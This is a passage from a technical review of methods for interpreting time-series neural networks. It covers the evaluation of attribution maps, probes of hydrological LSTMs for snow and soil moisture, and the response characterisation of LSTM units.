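The average covers each value of k, the number of readings removed, from one to the length of the pattern, and p is the network's confidence in its prediction. If p is 0.9 after removing the ten lowest-ranked readings and 0.4 after removing the ten highest-ranked, the difference at k = 10 is 0.5. A useful map should have an average difference above zero.

The maps scored better for class 1 on the overlap check in seven of the eight datasets, but better for class 0 on the removal check in six of the eight. The two scores for individual series were weakly correlated, with coefficients ranging from −0.18 to 0.291 across datasets and classes.

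For integrated gradients on one of the networks, the overlap score was 0.17 for weak sine waves and 0.26 for strong ones, but the degradation score with zeros as replacements was 0.78 for the weak waves and −0.07 for the strong ones. A researcher who had only the removal test would reject the maps that located the pattern better. A single average over both classes would hide this conflict.

We cannot tell from the disagreement which check was at fault. With level shifts, the maps tended to mark the points where the level changed but not the flat stretch between them. A network may need only those points, in which case the map is faithful and its overlap score is misleadingly low.

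### Planted signals and their limits

Researchers have often written their own code to plant signals, which makes results hard to compare. Baer (2026) published *xaitimesynth*, a shared tool for doing this. The user chooses a background, such as noise or a seasonal cycle, and a pattern for each class. The software adds them together and records where the pattern is. It can also place different patterns in different channels, so it could be used to test for the confusion between channels that Ismail and colleagues found.

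The package offers several ways to score a map. One measures the share of total importance that falls inside the planted window. Another checks only whether the highest importance value falls there, so a map can pass with one correct peak and noise everywhere else.

All these scores compare a map with the data, but the aim is to find out what the network did. If the planted pattern is the only difference between the classes, a network that classifies accurately must be using some consequence of that pattern, though not necessarily all of the pattern. For example, if ten channels carry the same signal and the network relies on one, a map that marks only that channel is faithful but has low recall, because it misses nine tenths of the planted signal.

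Adding a peak to one class and a dip to the other also changes the average of the whole series, so a network could take a shortcut and classify by that average without locating either shape. Baer warns about unintended differences of this kind. The worry is realistic, because the heartbeat network that Vielhaben and colleagues examined relied on the average level of its signal.

Real series are also messier than one isolated pattern in noise. The effects of rain, snowmelt and evaporation on a river overlap, and each changes from season to season. A method that fails on planted signals has a clear problem, at least when the network demonstrably uses those signals, but success on them is weaker evidence that the method will work on river data.

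### Retraining on the selected readings

Another test works on real recordings and reduces the problem of strange inputs. Pandey and colleagues used it to compare their classifier's explanations with twelve other methods:

1. Rank the time points of every series by importance.
2. Keep the top few percent and set all the others to zero, in both the training data and the test data.
3. Train a new network on what is left and record its accuracy.
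4. Keep a larger share and repeat, then compute the area under the curve of accuracy against the share kept.

Zeros appear throughout the new network's training data, so they are no longer unfamiliar input. The team averaged over four kinds of network, none of them an LSTM, so that the result would not depend on one design. A perfect score would be 100.

On recordings of brain activity during sleep, integrated gradients scored 83.2, close to the 84.0 of the team's own method and far above the 62.7 of a random ranking. On animal sounds it scored 63.7, below the 67.9 of a random ranking. A good result on one kind of signal therefore doesn't show that the method will work on another.

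Retraining also changes what the test measures. A high score shows that the selected points contain enough information for a new network to learn the task, but the original network may have relied on different points. The new network might even classify the series by the positions of the zeros, without using the readings, if the maps keep early readings for one class and late readings for the other.

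### Can people use a correct map?

A faithful map may still not help the person looking at it. *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) compared people's reactions to explanations of predictions about text, sensor data, images and sound. The study showed 455 people two explanations of the same prediction at a time and asked which was better. For text, a model classified tweets as positive or negative, and for sensor data, a model classified heartbeats in electrocardiograms.

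For tweets, people chose highlights made with SHAP, a common attribution method, in 59.9 percent of the comparisons that included them, but for heartbeats the figure was only 32.8 percent. They chose explanations that showed similar cases from the training data in 43.7 percent of such comparisons for tweets and 84.8 percent for heartbeats. The competing methods differed between the two tasks, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the reversal is large. People can see that two heartbeats have the same shape without knowing what the shape means, whereas the tweets offered as similar sometimes seemed unrelated.

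These choices measure how plausible the maps looked to participants. Some heartbeat maps highlighted flat stretches instead of the spikes, and participants may have disliked those maps even if the network did use the flat stretches. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers asked whether they agreed with the network's prediction. In the heartbeat task, the researchers had to tell them the correct answer first, because most could not have judged the prediction themselves.

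*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured understanding instead of preference. The researchers showed 200 people single-channel series with unlabelled axes and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each one. The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew its rule exactly. A series with an added peak was in class A, and a series with an added valley was in class B. Random ups and downs of similar size made the added peak or valley hard to find without the importance map, which showed where to look but not which class to choose.

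Each participant practised on 20 series with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Different groups saw maps that overlapped the true region by different amounts:

| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 percent overlap than at 100 percent, but the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Small gains in a map's measured correctness may therefore make little difference to the people who use it.

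Most people who saw completely correct maps still could not state the AI's rule, although it was much simpler than anything a trained recurrent network is likely to compute. In that group, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, but only 12 of them named the rule. Some of the others may have understood it but lacked the words, since everyday language has no vocabulary for bumps in an unlabelled line. Across all groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the series underneath.

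The study had no text version, so it can't show how much readable input would have helped. Its results suggest that asking people whether they understand a map is a poor way to check it. With 55 percent overlap, participants predicted barely better than chance, yet 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

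## When have hidden states of time-series networks been given a meaning?

The people who struggled to state the simulated AI's rule saw only an unlabelled line and didn't know what had produced it. A hydrologist examining a river-forecasting LSTM has much more to go on. Each channel has a name, and hydrology explains how rain reaches the river. Water collects in snow, soil and groundwater, and leaves each of these stores at a different rate. An LSTM also accumulates quantities and releases them later, so if it forecasts well, parts of its memory might rise and fall with the water in these stores. River forecasting is therefore the strongest case that the hidden states of a time-series network can be read.

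### Finding snow in an LSTM

Kratzert and colleagues studied two catchments in the United States, each an area of land that drains to one point on a river. In the first, 56 percent of precipitation fell at temperatures below freezing, and in the second, none did. They trained a separate ten-unit LSTM for each catchment on 15 years of weather and river flow, with no data on snow or soil moisture. The networks' forecasts for later years scored 0.76 and 0.72 out of a possible 1.

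Integrated gradients of the predicted flow showed how many days back the weather still had a noticeable influence. In the snowy catchment, summer forecasts depended on no more than the previous 10 to 20 days. The span grew during winter and levelled off in spring at 140 to 150 days, which reaches back to about when snow began to build up. It dropped sharply once the snow had melted. In the snow-free catchment, the span ranged from 10 to 15 days in the dry summer to about 120 days in the wet season. Both patterns match what hydrologists would expect.

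Kratzert and colleagues then compared each entry of the cell state with the water held in snow, in the upper soil and in deeper ground. Their data set had no measurements of these stores, so they used values from an established hydrological model of the same catchments. Several entries correlated strongly with the modelled snow, and several others with both soil stores at once. They could not explain why the correlations with deep storage were higher in the snow-free catchment, where groundwater supplies a smaller share of the flow (44 percent, against 66 percent in the snowy one).

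A correlation with snow is weak evidence by itself, because a unit that only tracked the time of year would also correlate with snow. Applying integrated gradients to unit 4, whose stored value had the highest correlation with snow, gave stronger evidence. Precipitation raised this value and solar radiation lowered it, and the weather influenced it only at temperatures around or below freezing. The value began to build up in October and fell once the nights were no longer freezing. A snow store should behave this way, whereas a unit that only tracked the time of year wouldn't be expected to respond to precipitation only in the cold. However, the detailed analysis covers one unit in one year, so it can't show how often such units occur.

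### How a probe is fitted and scored

Comparing one unit at a time can miss a quantity that an LSTM spreads over several. Suppose unit 1 stores snow plus recent rain, and unit 2 stores recent rain alone. Neither follows snow closely, but the first minus the second is exactly the snow. A linear probe searches for combinations like this one:

```
estimate(t) = b + w_1 c_1(t) + w_2 c_2(t) + ... + w_n c_n(t)
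```

Here c_1(t) to c_n(t) are the entries of the cell state on day t. In the example, w_1 is 1, w_2 is −1 and the other weights are 0. To fit the probe, a researcher runs the trained network over the data without further training, saves the cell state for each day, and pairs it with the known amount of snow that day. An ordinary regression then finds the weights that give the smallest squared error.

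Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, added a penalty for large weights, so their probe minimised:

```
½ × mean squared error + 0.15 × sum of |w_k| + 0.425 × sum of w_k²
```

The first penalty pushes the weights of uninformative units to exactly zero. The second spreads the weight evenly over units that carry similar information. Keeping the probe linear also limits how much it can compute. A large neural network used as a probe might work out soil moisture from weather information stored in the LSTM, and a high score would then reflect the probe's ability more than the LSTM's.

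The usual score for a probe is the correlation between its estimates and the known values, which ignores any constant error. If soil moisture goes from 30 to 35 to 32 and the probe's estimates are 10, 15 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every estimate is 20 too low.

### Soil moisture and snow in 669 catchments

Lees and colleagues used such probes on a much larger scale. They trained one LSTM with a 64-entry cell state to predict river flow in 669 catchments in Great Britain. Its inputs were a year of daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited), along with 21 fixed properties of each catchment, such as soil texture. Soil moisture and snow data were neither inputs nor training targets.

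The known values for the probes came from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions that covers snow and four layers of soil down to 289 cm. The researchers fitted one probe per soil layer and used the same weights for every catchment. This was demanding because the same combination of units had to track soil moisture in both the Scottish Highlands and East Anglia. From the top layer to the bottom, the median correlations across catchments were 0.85, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.77.

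Two control experiments tested whether the probes were picking up information about a specific place and time. In one, the probe had to estimate soil moisture in one catchment from the cell state for another. In the other, the researchers shifted the cell states by 180 days. The appendix on these controls gives slightly higher correlations for the original probes than the main results do:

| Soil layer | Original | Wrong catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
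|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The wrong-catchment scores are high because soils across Britain tend to become wetter and drier together. To judge how much information the LSTM holds about a particular catchment, a correlation of 0.90 should therefore be compared with about 0.76 rather than zero. Neither control shows how much training contributed. Soil moisture depends heavily on past rain, so a few fading averages like the rainfall unit's, each with a different time constant, might also produce a respectable correlation. Fitting the same probe to such averages, or to an untrained LSTM, would help show what training added.

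The probes followed changes in soil moisture well but often got its average level wrong, especially in unusually wet or dry catchments. A small nonlinear probe estimated the average level better. The LSTM's memory therefore contains information about the average level, but in a form that a single weighted sum cannot extract.

Snow was harder to find. Only 33 of the catchments received more than 5 percent of their precipitation as snow, and when Lees and colleagues fitted a snow probe to all 669, every weight shrank to zero. A probe fitted to only the 33 snowy catchments reached a median correlation of 0.84. (They describe this as 84 percent of the variance, but squaring the correlation gives about 71 percent.) The LSTM was the same in both cases, so a researcher who had tried only the first probe would have wrongly concluded that it had no information about snow.

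Lees and colleagues report that the findings held when they retrained the LSTM from different random starting weights, although they present detailed results for only one run. They also fitted probes to satellite estimates of soil moisture and got a lower median correlation, 0.64. The satellites sense only the top few centimetres of soil, and their daily readings are noisy. The satellite estimates and ERA5-Land had a median correlation of 0.50 with each other, so some of the drop probably comes from the satellite data rather than the LSTM.

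### What took the place of word meanings

When researchers coloured text by a unit's value, readers had to name the unit and then judge whether the name fitted. In the river studies, the names came from hydrology before anyone looked inside the network, and researchers could calculate how well a unit matched a separate data series for each water store. Hydrological theory also predicted which weather should fill or empty a store. If the supposed snow unit's value had grown during warm summer rain, Kratzert and colleagues would have had good reason to reject the name.

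Hydrologists have names for their channels and also for quantities that lie between the inputs and the output, as a hidden state does. Named channels alone would not have been enough. The air-pollution experts who worked with Shen and colleagues had those too, but ended up with descriptions such as "more sensitive to PM2.5". Traders have a comparable intermediate quantity in volatility, the strength of price fluctuations, but no instrument records a share's true volatility. For a machine with a channel labelled only "sensor 14", an interpreter has neither a theory nor a second series to compare with the hidden state.

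Some of the reference data were themselves calculated from weather by models, so they were not a fully independent check on the LSTMs. Kratzert and colleagues compared their LSTMs with another hydrological model, and ERA5-Land calculates soil moisture without using any soil measurements. A high correlation with these references therefore shows that the LSTM keeps much the same information about past weather as models that hydrologists designed by hand. This is still meaningful because those models have named water stores and have been used for decades. The satellite comparison comes closest to a test against measurements, and it gave the weakest match.

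### Good forecasts without matching stores

Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, got a less encouraging result. They used a hydrological simulator to generate 200 years of weather, snow, soil water and river flow for a catchment in Minnesota, so they knew the true values exactly. They then trained a 28-unit LSTM to predict the flow from the weather, and picked out the units that correlated best with soil water and snowpack. These units followed the two quantities, but the agreement was "not very high". For instance, the snow unit declined much more gradually than the snowpack.

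An LSTM could copy a quick melt by closing its forget gate in warm weather, but that unit had not learned to do this. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that the network needed more training data, or that a standard LSTM may not suit such stores. They also trained two more LSTMs to estimate snowpack and soil water, and gave these estimates to the flow model as extra inputs. The flow model's score on test data rose from 0.62 to 0.73, so the original network had evidently not captured everything useful about the stores. A probe might have found a closer match than single units did, because it can combine several units.

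Lees and colleagues argue that a network trained only to predict flow learns about snow and soil because, when it has to fit hundreds of catchments, the real physical relationships are easier to learn than separate spurious patterns for every catchment. Wang and Gupta (2026) give reasons for caution in *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*. They trained models separately for each of 513 US catchments, comparing small LSTMs with networks whose units must account for all the water that enters and leaves. The best models of each kind had the same median score, 0.90 out of 1, despite their different internal structures.

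Wang and Gupta also arranged the water-conserving units in two ways, along a fixed route based on hydrological theory and in a more flexible network. The two arrangements led to the same design in only 34 percent of catchments, although they agreed on the number of stores in about 75 percent. Further training on river flow could change what a unit did, so one that started as a snow store might not remain one. They conclude that accurate predictions do not identify a catchment's physical stores. Each model covered a single catchment, so the study does not show whether a network trained on hundreds has less freedom, as the argument by Lees and colleagues implies.

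Building conservation of water into a network doesn't determine what each unit means. *MC-LSTM* (2021) introduced an LSTM that conserves mass, and in one catchment the sum of some of its memory entries tracked modelled snow. A newer model of this type, in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026), has a fast and a slow water store, each made up of dozens of entries. Individual entries have no hydrological meaning, and only their sum represents stored water.

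Outside hydrology, Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues (2027), in *Non-Linear Mechanical Field Reconstruction Coupling Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained an LSTM to predict the average stress in a simulated material as it is deformed in changing directions. Mechanics also has named hidden quantities, called internal variables. One is the accumulated plastic strain, a running total of permanent deformation. It stays constant during elastic deformation, from which the material would spring back.

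The LSTM predicted stress with an error of about 3 percent, even on a loading sequence twice as long as those in its training data. Yet most of its 64 units did not behave like internal variables, which either grow or stay constant. Some units stayed active throughout, while others reacted briefly when the direction of loading changed. Guevara Garban and colleagues suggest that the hidden state mixes quickly changing quantities, such as stress, with a record of permanent changes, but they do not settle its physical meaning. They examined individual units and the main directions of variation, so a probe might still find accumulated plastic strain in some other combination of units. This would be easy to test because the simulation provides the true value of that strain.

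### A successful probe does not show use

To make up for the lack of volatility measurements, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, simulated the returns of six assets, so they knew the volatility at every step. Their networks took 21 past returns per asset as input and were trained to predict the next squared return. One was a small Transformer, which can combine information across assets through attention. The other was a feed-forward network without attention or recurrence, which processed each asset separately.

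Attention did not seem necessary to work out the volatility, because a probe did almost as well on the plain network as on the Transformer. With a training objective suited to the task, it explained 90 percent of the variance in volatility from the plain network's internal activity and 91 percent from the Transformer's. When Huang and Wang made volatility more persistent in the simulated data, the probe's score rose from 0.29 to 0.90 for both networks. Its success thus depended far more on how much the data revealed about volatility than on the type of network, so it could not identify the mechanism that a network used.

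The networks' output layers also did not always learn to use all the information a probe could recover. In the Transformer trained to minimise squared error, a probe recovered 88 percent of the variance in volatility, but the network's own output weights recovered only 75 percent. Replacing those weights with the probe's reduced the average absolute error of the forecasts, for example from 0.873 to 0.836 when volatility followed a 30-step cycle.

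Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, measured this gap in nine general-purpose forecasting models, most of them Transformers. They generated pairs of artificial histories that shared the same random noise and differed in one property, such as the slope of a trend. Since they knew the rule behind each series, they also knew how the two futures should differ. They compared this expected change with the change in the model's forecast:

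```
response = sum of (forecast change × expected change) / sum of (expected change)²
```

The researchers first subtracted from the expected change and the forecast change their own averages over the forecast period. Suppose a steeper trend should raise the next three values by 1, 2 and 3, but the forecast rises by 0.5, 1 and 1.5. After subtraction, the expected change is −1, 0 and 1 and the forecast change is −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the response is 0.5. A negative response means the forecast moved in the wrong direction. The researchers then divided the response by that of an ideal forecaster that knew the rule, and scaled the probe scores in a similar way, so that 1 is a good result on both measures.

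With seven properties and nine models, there were 63 combinations. The probe score was above 0.95 in 42 of them, but the median response across all 63 was only 0.46. Even among the 42, the response was below 0.5 in 20 cases, and in five of these the forecast moved in the wrong direction. The results for the slope of a trend show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Model | Probe score for slope | Forecast response to slope |
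|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |

A probe can read the slope almost perfectly from Timer-XL, yet a steeper trend in the input moves its forecast in the wrong direction. TimesFM 3's forecasts respond to the slope almost exactly as they should, but the probe largely fails to find it, and a nonlinear probe did not solve the problem. The information must still reach the forecast, perhaps in a form or by a route that the probes missed, so a failed probe does not show that a model ignores a quantity.

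To explain the weak responses, Yang and colleagues edited the hidden states directly. In every combination they found an edit that produced roughly the right change in the forecast, so the later layers could respond. But when they changed the input instead, 99.6 percent of the resulting change in the hidden state, measured by squared size, lay in directions that have no immediate effect on the forecast. This resembles the unit that tracks temperature but whose outgoing weights are all zero, except that here the information is spread over many dimensions. Yang and colleagues also warn that a successful edit does not prove that the model normally uses that direction, which is the problem Makelov and colleagues found with activation patching.

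Probe scores were still informative in some cases. For the frequency of an oscillation, which was harder to decode, models with higher probe scores tended to have better responses, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When the researchers added artificial trends to real recordings, the response was negative on one data set but reached 0.89 on electricity data.

For the river models, then, decoding soil moisture from an LSTM does not establish that its flow forecasts depend on soil moisture. Lees and colleagues reason that the cell state's contents must be useful because training shapes them to reduce forecast errors. That is likely true of the cell state as a whole, but the part a probe picks out might be a by-product. Kratzert and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence of use. Their spring forecasts depended on weather from the whole winter, and that influence could reach the output only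 through the LSTM's memory. Unit 4 plausibly carries it, but they did not test this by switching the unit off. One test would be to lower the unit's stored snow value at the end of March and let the network continue. If the forecasts depend on unit 4, the predicted flow should fall during the melt season and be almost unchanged by late summer.

### Quantities that nobody measured

Lees and colleagues acknowledge that their probes could test only for known processes. They point out that most conventional hydrological models already include soil moisture and snow, yet LSTMs often forecast better, so the advantage probably comes from something else, such as how the two interact, or human activities like withdrawing water and operating reservoirs. Probes for snow and soil moisture will mostly detect what the LSTM has in common with older models and may miss what makes it better. Lees and colleagues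 suggest looking next at the parts of the cell state that match neither soil moisture nor snow.

In *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026) tried to find meaningful concepts without choosing them in advance. They studied a 256-unit LSTM that predicts flow in 5,203 catchments around the world, using only days in the top 10 percent of flow. For each of these days, they computed how much every channel contributed to the prediction and summarised the scores over seven periods, from the last three days to more than six months earlier. They used expert judgement only after a clustering algorithm had sorted the days into six groups, which received names such as "Delayed Snowmelt" and "Convective Flash Flood".

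They then trained a small network to predict a day's group from the LSTM's hidden state. This is also a probe, but its target comes from the LSTM's own attributions, so it needs no measured quantity. To test how much the six groups captured, they reconstructed the LSTM's flow predictions from the group probabilities and the fixed properties of each catchment. On later years, the reconstruction reached a median score of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for a standard neural network. The groups therefore account for much, but not all, of the LSTM's behaviour on high-flow days.

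This is weaker evidence about the LSTM's memory than the earlier snow results. The inputs included snow and four layers of soil moisture, so a snowmelt group may just reflect the snow channel, whereas the LSTM that Kratzert and colleagues trained had to build up its record of snow from the weather. The method also still relies on named channels. If the channels were only numbered, the algorithm could still sort the floods into the same six groups, but a hydrologist couldn't tell which ones involved snow. Researchers who extract learned features from weather and clinical models without labels have the same problem naming what they find.

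## Can test signals replace examples that people can read?

Researchers can choose what signals to feed into a network even when nobody can say what its input channels measure. Engineers test an unfamiliar filter or amplifier this way, by applying a simple signal, such as a sudden jump in voltage, and recording the output. In 2018 Hasani and colleagues applied the same approach to LSTMs and called it response characterisation. They take one unit out of a trained network, feed it two artificial signals and describe its output with a few numbers, so nobody has to recognise anything in the data.

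### A step and a sine wave

To isolate a unit, Hasani and colleagues extract the input and recurrent weights that belong to it and run it as a very small LSTM of its own, without the other units. They then feed it these signals:

```
step:        x_t = 0 for the first half of the test, then 1
sine wave:   x_t = sin(2π f t)
```

The table defines their five measures, with y_t as the unit's output. The last column applies them to the rainfall unit, c_t = 0.9 c_(t-1) + 0.1 x_t, using a wave that repeats every ten steps.

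| Measure | Definition | Rainfall unit |
|---|---|---|
| Output change | Final output after the step, minus the output before it | 1 |
| Settling time | Steps from the jump until the output comes within 90 percent of its final value | 22 |
| Amplitude | Distance from the bottom to the top of the output wave | About 0.34 (input wave: 2) |
| Frequency | Strongest frequency in the output | One cycle per 10 steps, as in the input |
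| Correlation | Sum over all steps of (x_t − average x) × (y_t − average y) | About 3.8 in a test of 100 steps |

After n time steps, the rainfall unit's response to the step input is 1 − 0.9^n. This is 0.891 after 21 time steps and 0.902 after 22, so the settling time is 22 time steps, or about 2.3 times the time constant. The output change shows how strongly a unit responds and in which direction. Hasani and colleagues call a unit inhibitory if its output change is negative, meaning that its output falls when the input rises.

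Two of the measures are easy to misread. The correlation grows with the amplitude and the length of the test, so it is not limited to the range −1 to 1 like the usual coefficient. It is also zero for a unit that follows the wave a quarter of a cycle late, however strong the response. The other measure, frequency, does not change when a unit only delays its input, although Hasani and colleagues take a changed frequency as a sign that the unit shifts the input's phase. The rainfall unit, for example, lags the ten-step wave by about 1.7 steps and still completes one cycle every ten steps. A new dominant frequency shows instead that the unit does more than scale and add its inputs.

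### Digits, share prices, carbon dioxide and proteins

The first experiment used an LSTM with 64 units that classified handwritten digits from 784 pixels, read one at a time. Hasani and colleagues ranked the units by how long each took to settle in isolation. They then gave the intact network an image of a 6 and plotted every unit's activity in that order. Units with short settling times reacted almost immediately to changes in the pixels, and those with long ones reacted somewhat later. The match is encouraging because the ranking came from isolated units and the recording from the whole network, but they judged it by eye from an example digit.

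They went on to train LSTMs with 128 units on four kinds of data: the same digits, prices of the S&P 500 share index, carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and protein sequences, where the task was to classify the protein's local structure. These are the averages across units, with the spread after the ± sign:

| Network | Settling time | Output change | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6.96 ± 4.08 | −0.04 ± 0.58 | 0.73 ± 0.30 |
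| Share prices | 5.62 ± 1.73 | 0.02 ± 0.16 | 0.31 ± 0.05 |
| Carbon dioxide | 5.65 ± 1.64 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |
| Proteins | 7.96 ± 6.65 | 0.08 ± 0.54 | 0.68 ± 0.22 |

The average output change is near zero everywhere because positive and negative responses cancel, so the spread is a better measure of how strongly the units respond.

Hasani and colleagues say that the protein network had the fastest dynamics, with the smallest settling times, but their own averages give it the longest settling time, 7.96. These statements could both be true if the network has many very fast units and a few very slow ones, which would fit its spread, by far the largest of any network. Readers can't confirm this without the medians, so the claim that the protein network was fastest is unreliable. The comparison also has limited meaning because a step is one pixel in the digits network and one position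 along a chain of amino acids in the protein network.

### Removing one unit at a time

A unit can respond strongly to a test signal even if the network does not rely on it. Hasani and colleagues therefore ablated each of the 128 units in turn and compared the resulting increase in error with the unit's output change and amplitude.

The measures worked best on the carbon dioxide and digits networks. Removing a unit with a high amplitude, or with a large output change in either direction, tended to disrupt the carbon dioxide forecast more, and removing such units greatly reduced accuracy on digits. The relationship was weak for share prices. Most units there had similar amplitudes, and only those near the ends of the rankings stood out, such as the eight or nine with the highest amplitude.

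In the protein network, the average damage stayed flat along both rankings. Hasani and colleagues count this as another success because the measures had predicted roughly equal contributions from all units. Their averages don't support that claim very well. The spread in output change was 0.54, almost as large as in the digits network and more than four times that in the carbon dioxide network. If a large output change marks an important unit, removing different units from the protein network should have caused clearly different amounts of damage. It seems fairer to say that the measures failed to predict the damage in this network.

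These test signals may be a poor match for amino acids, which are symbols, like letters. No protein corresponds to a smooth wave. If that explains the result, test signals work least well on data made of discrete symbols, which is the opposite weakness to that of methods developed for text.

Even the better results are hard to quantify. Hasani and colleagues smoothed the damage with a moving average along each ranking and compared the curves, but gave no correlation between a unit's measures and the damage from removing it. They also did not test whether a simpler ranking, such as one based on each unit's outgoing weights, would do as well. The isolated test does not account for these weights, which affect how much each unit contributes. A unit whose output swings by 0.8 contributes only 0.08 through a weight of 0.1, whereas one that swings by 0.2 contributes 0.20 through a weight of 1.

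### Larger networks

Hasani and colleagues also retrained the networks at sizes from 32 to 320 units. The amplitude of the average unit's response fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of units. They attribute this to each unit having to contribute less when more units share the work. This is plausible, but common ways of choosing starting weights also make the weights smaller in larger networks. Measuring untrained networks of the same sizes would show how much of the decline comes from training.

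Settling times hardly changed with network size, except in the protein network, where they fell rapidly as it grew. Hasani and colleagues found that this network was heavily overfitting, and suggested that its extra units were memorising pieces of the training data. An unusual trend in settling times could therefore be a warning sign during debugging.

For the other data sets, they concluded that an LSTM of any size learns the delays present in the data. An untrained network would have been a useful control here too. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby gave 0.73 as a typical forget gate value at the start of training. A memory with that value settles in eight steps, and the averages in the table range from 5.6 to 8. The table's units are not given in the paper, but if they are steps, the settling times may partly reflect how the LSTMs were initialized.

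### What the signals leave out

Engineers can rely on so few test signals because many of their devices are linear, meaning that the response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the responses. The rainfall unit is linear too. A single day with 10 mm of rain is the same as a step up of 10 followed by a step down of 10 a day later. On day 3, the unit therefore holds

```
10 × (1 − 0.9³) − 10 × (1 − 0.9²) = 2.71 − 1.90 = 0.81
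```

which matches the value in the first worked example. Any other record of rain can be built from steps in the same way, so the step response contains everything there is to know about this unit.

A test signal that only jumps upwards can give the wrong timescale for an LSTM unit, because the unit's gates depend on its inputs. For example, a unit's forget gate might be 0.5 when the input is 1 and 0.99 when the input is 0. When the input jumps to 1, the memory settles in four steps. When the input returns to 0, the memory takes 230 steps to lose 90 percent of its content. Since the test includes only the upward jump, we would classify the unit as fast, even though it can hold a value for hundreds of steps.

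The digits network may contain units like this. Its average settling time was about seven steps, a quarter of one row of pixels, but the network had to combine evidence from all 28 rows, so some part of it preserved information for much longer than the isolated test suggests.

The long memory could also come from the connections between units, which isolation removes. Take two units that each copy the other's previous value, one of them with the sign reversed:

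```
a_t = b_(t-1)
b_t = −a_(t-1)
```

If the two units start at a = 1 and b = 0, they pass through (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) before returning to (1, 0), and they repeat this four-step cycle indefinitely. Neither unit has a connection to itself, so neither has any memory in isolation. In a network of 128 units, each unit may receive signals from 127 others. Measuring units one by one can't detect patterns of this kind, which is one reason to study the whole network's movement around its fixed points instead.

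Hasani and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that an LSTM's range of behaviour is broad and "cannot be fully captured by fundamental input sequences", and claim only that their signals reach practically useful regions of it. Those regions still depend on the training data, because the method sets the signals according to that data's number of channels, main frequencies and range of values. Software can calculate all of these without any information about what a channel measures. But real channels vary together in ways that simple signals do not, and a step in every weather channel at once could describe weather that never occurs.

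### From a settling time to a name

The five measures describe how a unit responds but don't identify what it represents. A unit that settles in 22 steps could equally hold a record of rain or a moving average of share prices. A time scale can still narrow the possibilities if something in the world has a known response time.

Fuel moisture, which affects how easily wildfires start and spread, is a good example. Researchers class fuels by how long they take to respond to the weather: 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 hours, depending on their size. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* models this kind of process with an equation of the same form as the rainfall unit's. If a fuel has a time constant of 10 hours and the readings are hourly, the share kept at each step is e^(−1/10), or about 0.905, and the settling time is about 23 hours. The thesis proves that an LSTM can approximate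 any such process as closely as desired. It also adapts an LSTM trained on 10-hour fuels to the other three classes by changing a small fraction of its parameters, with accuracy comparable to that of established methods that change far more. Researchers can therefore adjust response speed in a trained LSTM as well as measure it.

But the same equation describes a warm object cooling to the temperature of its surroundings. A unit that settles in 23 hours might track moisture or temperature, and we can't tell which from the step response alone. To name the unit, we also need to know which channels feed it and which processes are plausible.

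When the input channels are named, a researcher could design more informative signals than a simple step. To test the supposed snow unit that Kratzert and colleagues found, the researcher could hold the temperature at −5 degrees while adding steady precipitation, then stop the precipitation and raise the temperature to 10 degrees. The unit's stored value should rise during the cold period and fall during the warm one. If it also rises when the same precipitation arrives at 10 degrees, "snow" is the wrong name for the unit. Running this test on the intact LSTM would also preserve the connections between units.

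### When can outputs reveal the state behind them?

Hasani and colleagues justify their method with observability, a concept from control theory. A system is observable if, for any two different starting states, some sequence of inputs leads to different outputs. They regard observability as a necessary condition for interpreting a dynamical system.

Suppose a model has two memory units and we see only the sum of their values. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce an output of 1. If the first unit keeps 0.9 of its value per step and the second keeps 0.5, the next outputs are 0.9 and 0.5, so we can tell which state the model started in. If both units keep 0.9, the two outputs are the same at every step. Further input does not help, because it adds the same amount to both outputs.

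Hasani and colleagues summarise results from the 1990s that make it possible to check a plain recurrent network's observability from its weights. The network is observable if its recurrent weight matrix is invertible and every unit directly affects the output through at least one non-zero output weight. The result also requires that every unit has non-zero input weights and that no two units have equal or exactly opposite weights.

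There is no comparable check for the LSTM. Hasani and colleagues examined its parts separately and found that the gates and the candidate are observable on their own. The cell state is more difficult because the forget gate multiplies it by a value that changes with the input. They could not define the observable region mathematically, and presented response characterisation as an experimental way to find parts of it.

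The experiments do not really test observability. That would require starting the same system from two different states and looking for an input that makes the outputs differ, whereas the five measures describe the response to a fixed signal. Interpretation may not require observability anyway, since anyone who has the trained network can read its hidden state directly. Observability is more useful as a limit on how hidden states are named. If two states can never lead to different outputs, a name that distinguishes them describes a difference that cannot affect the forecasts.

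### Designing networks that are easier to read

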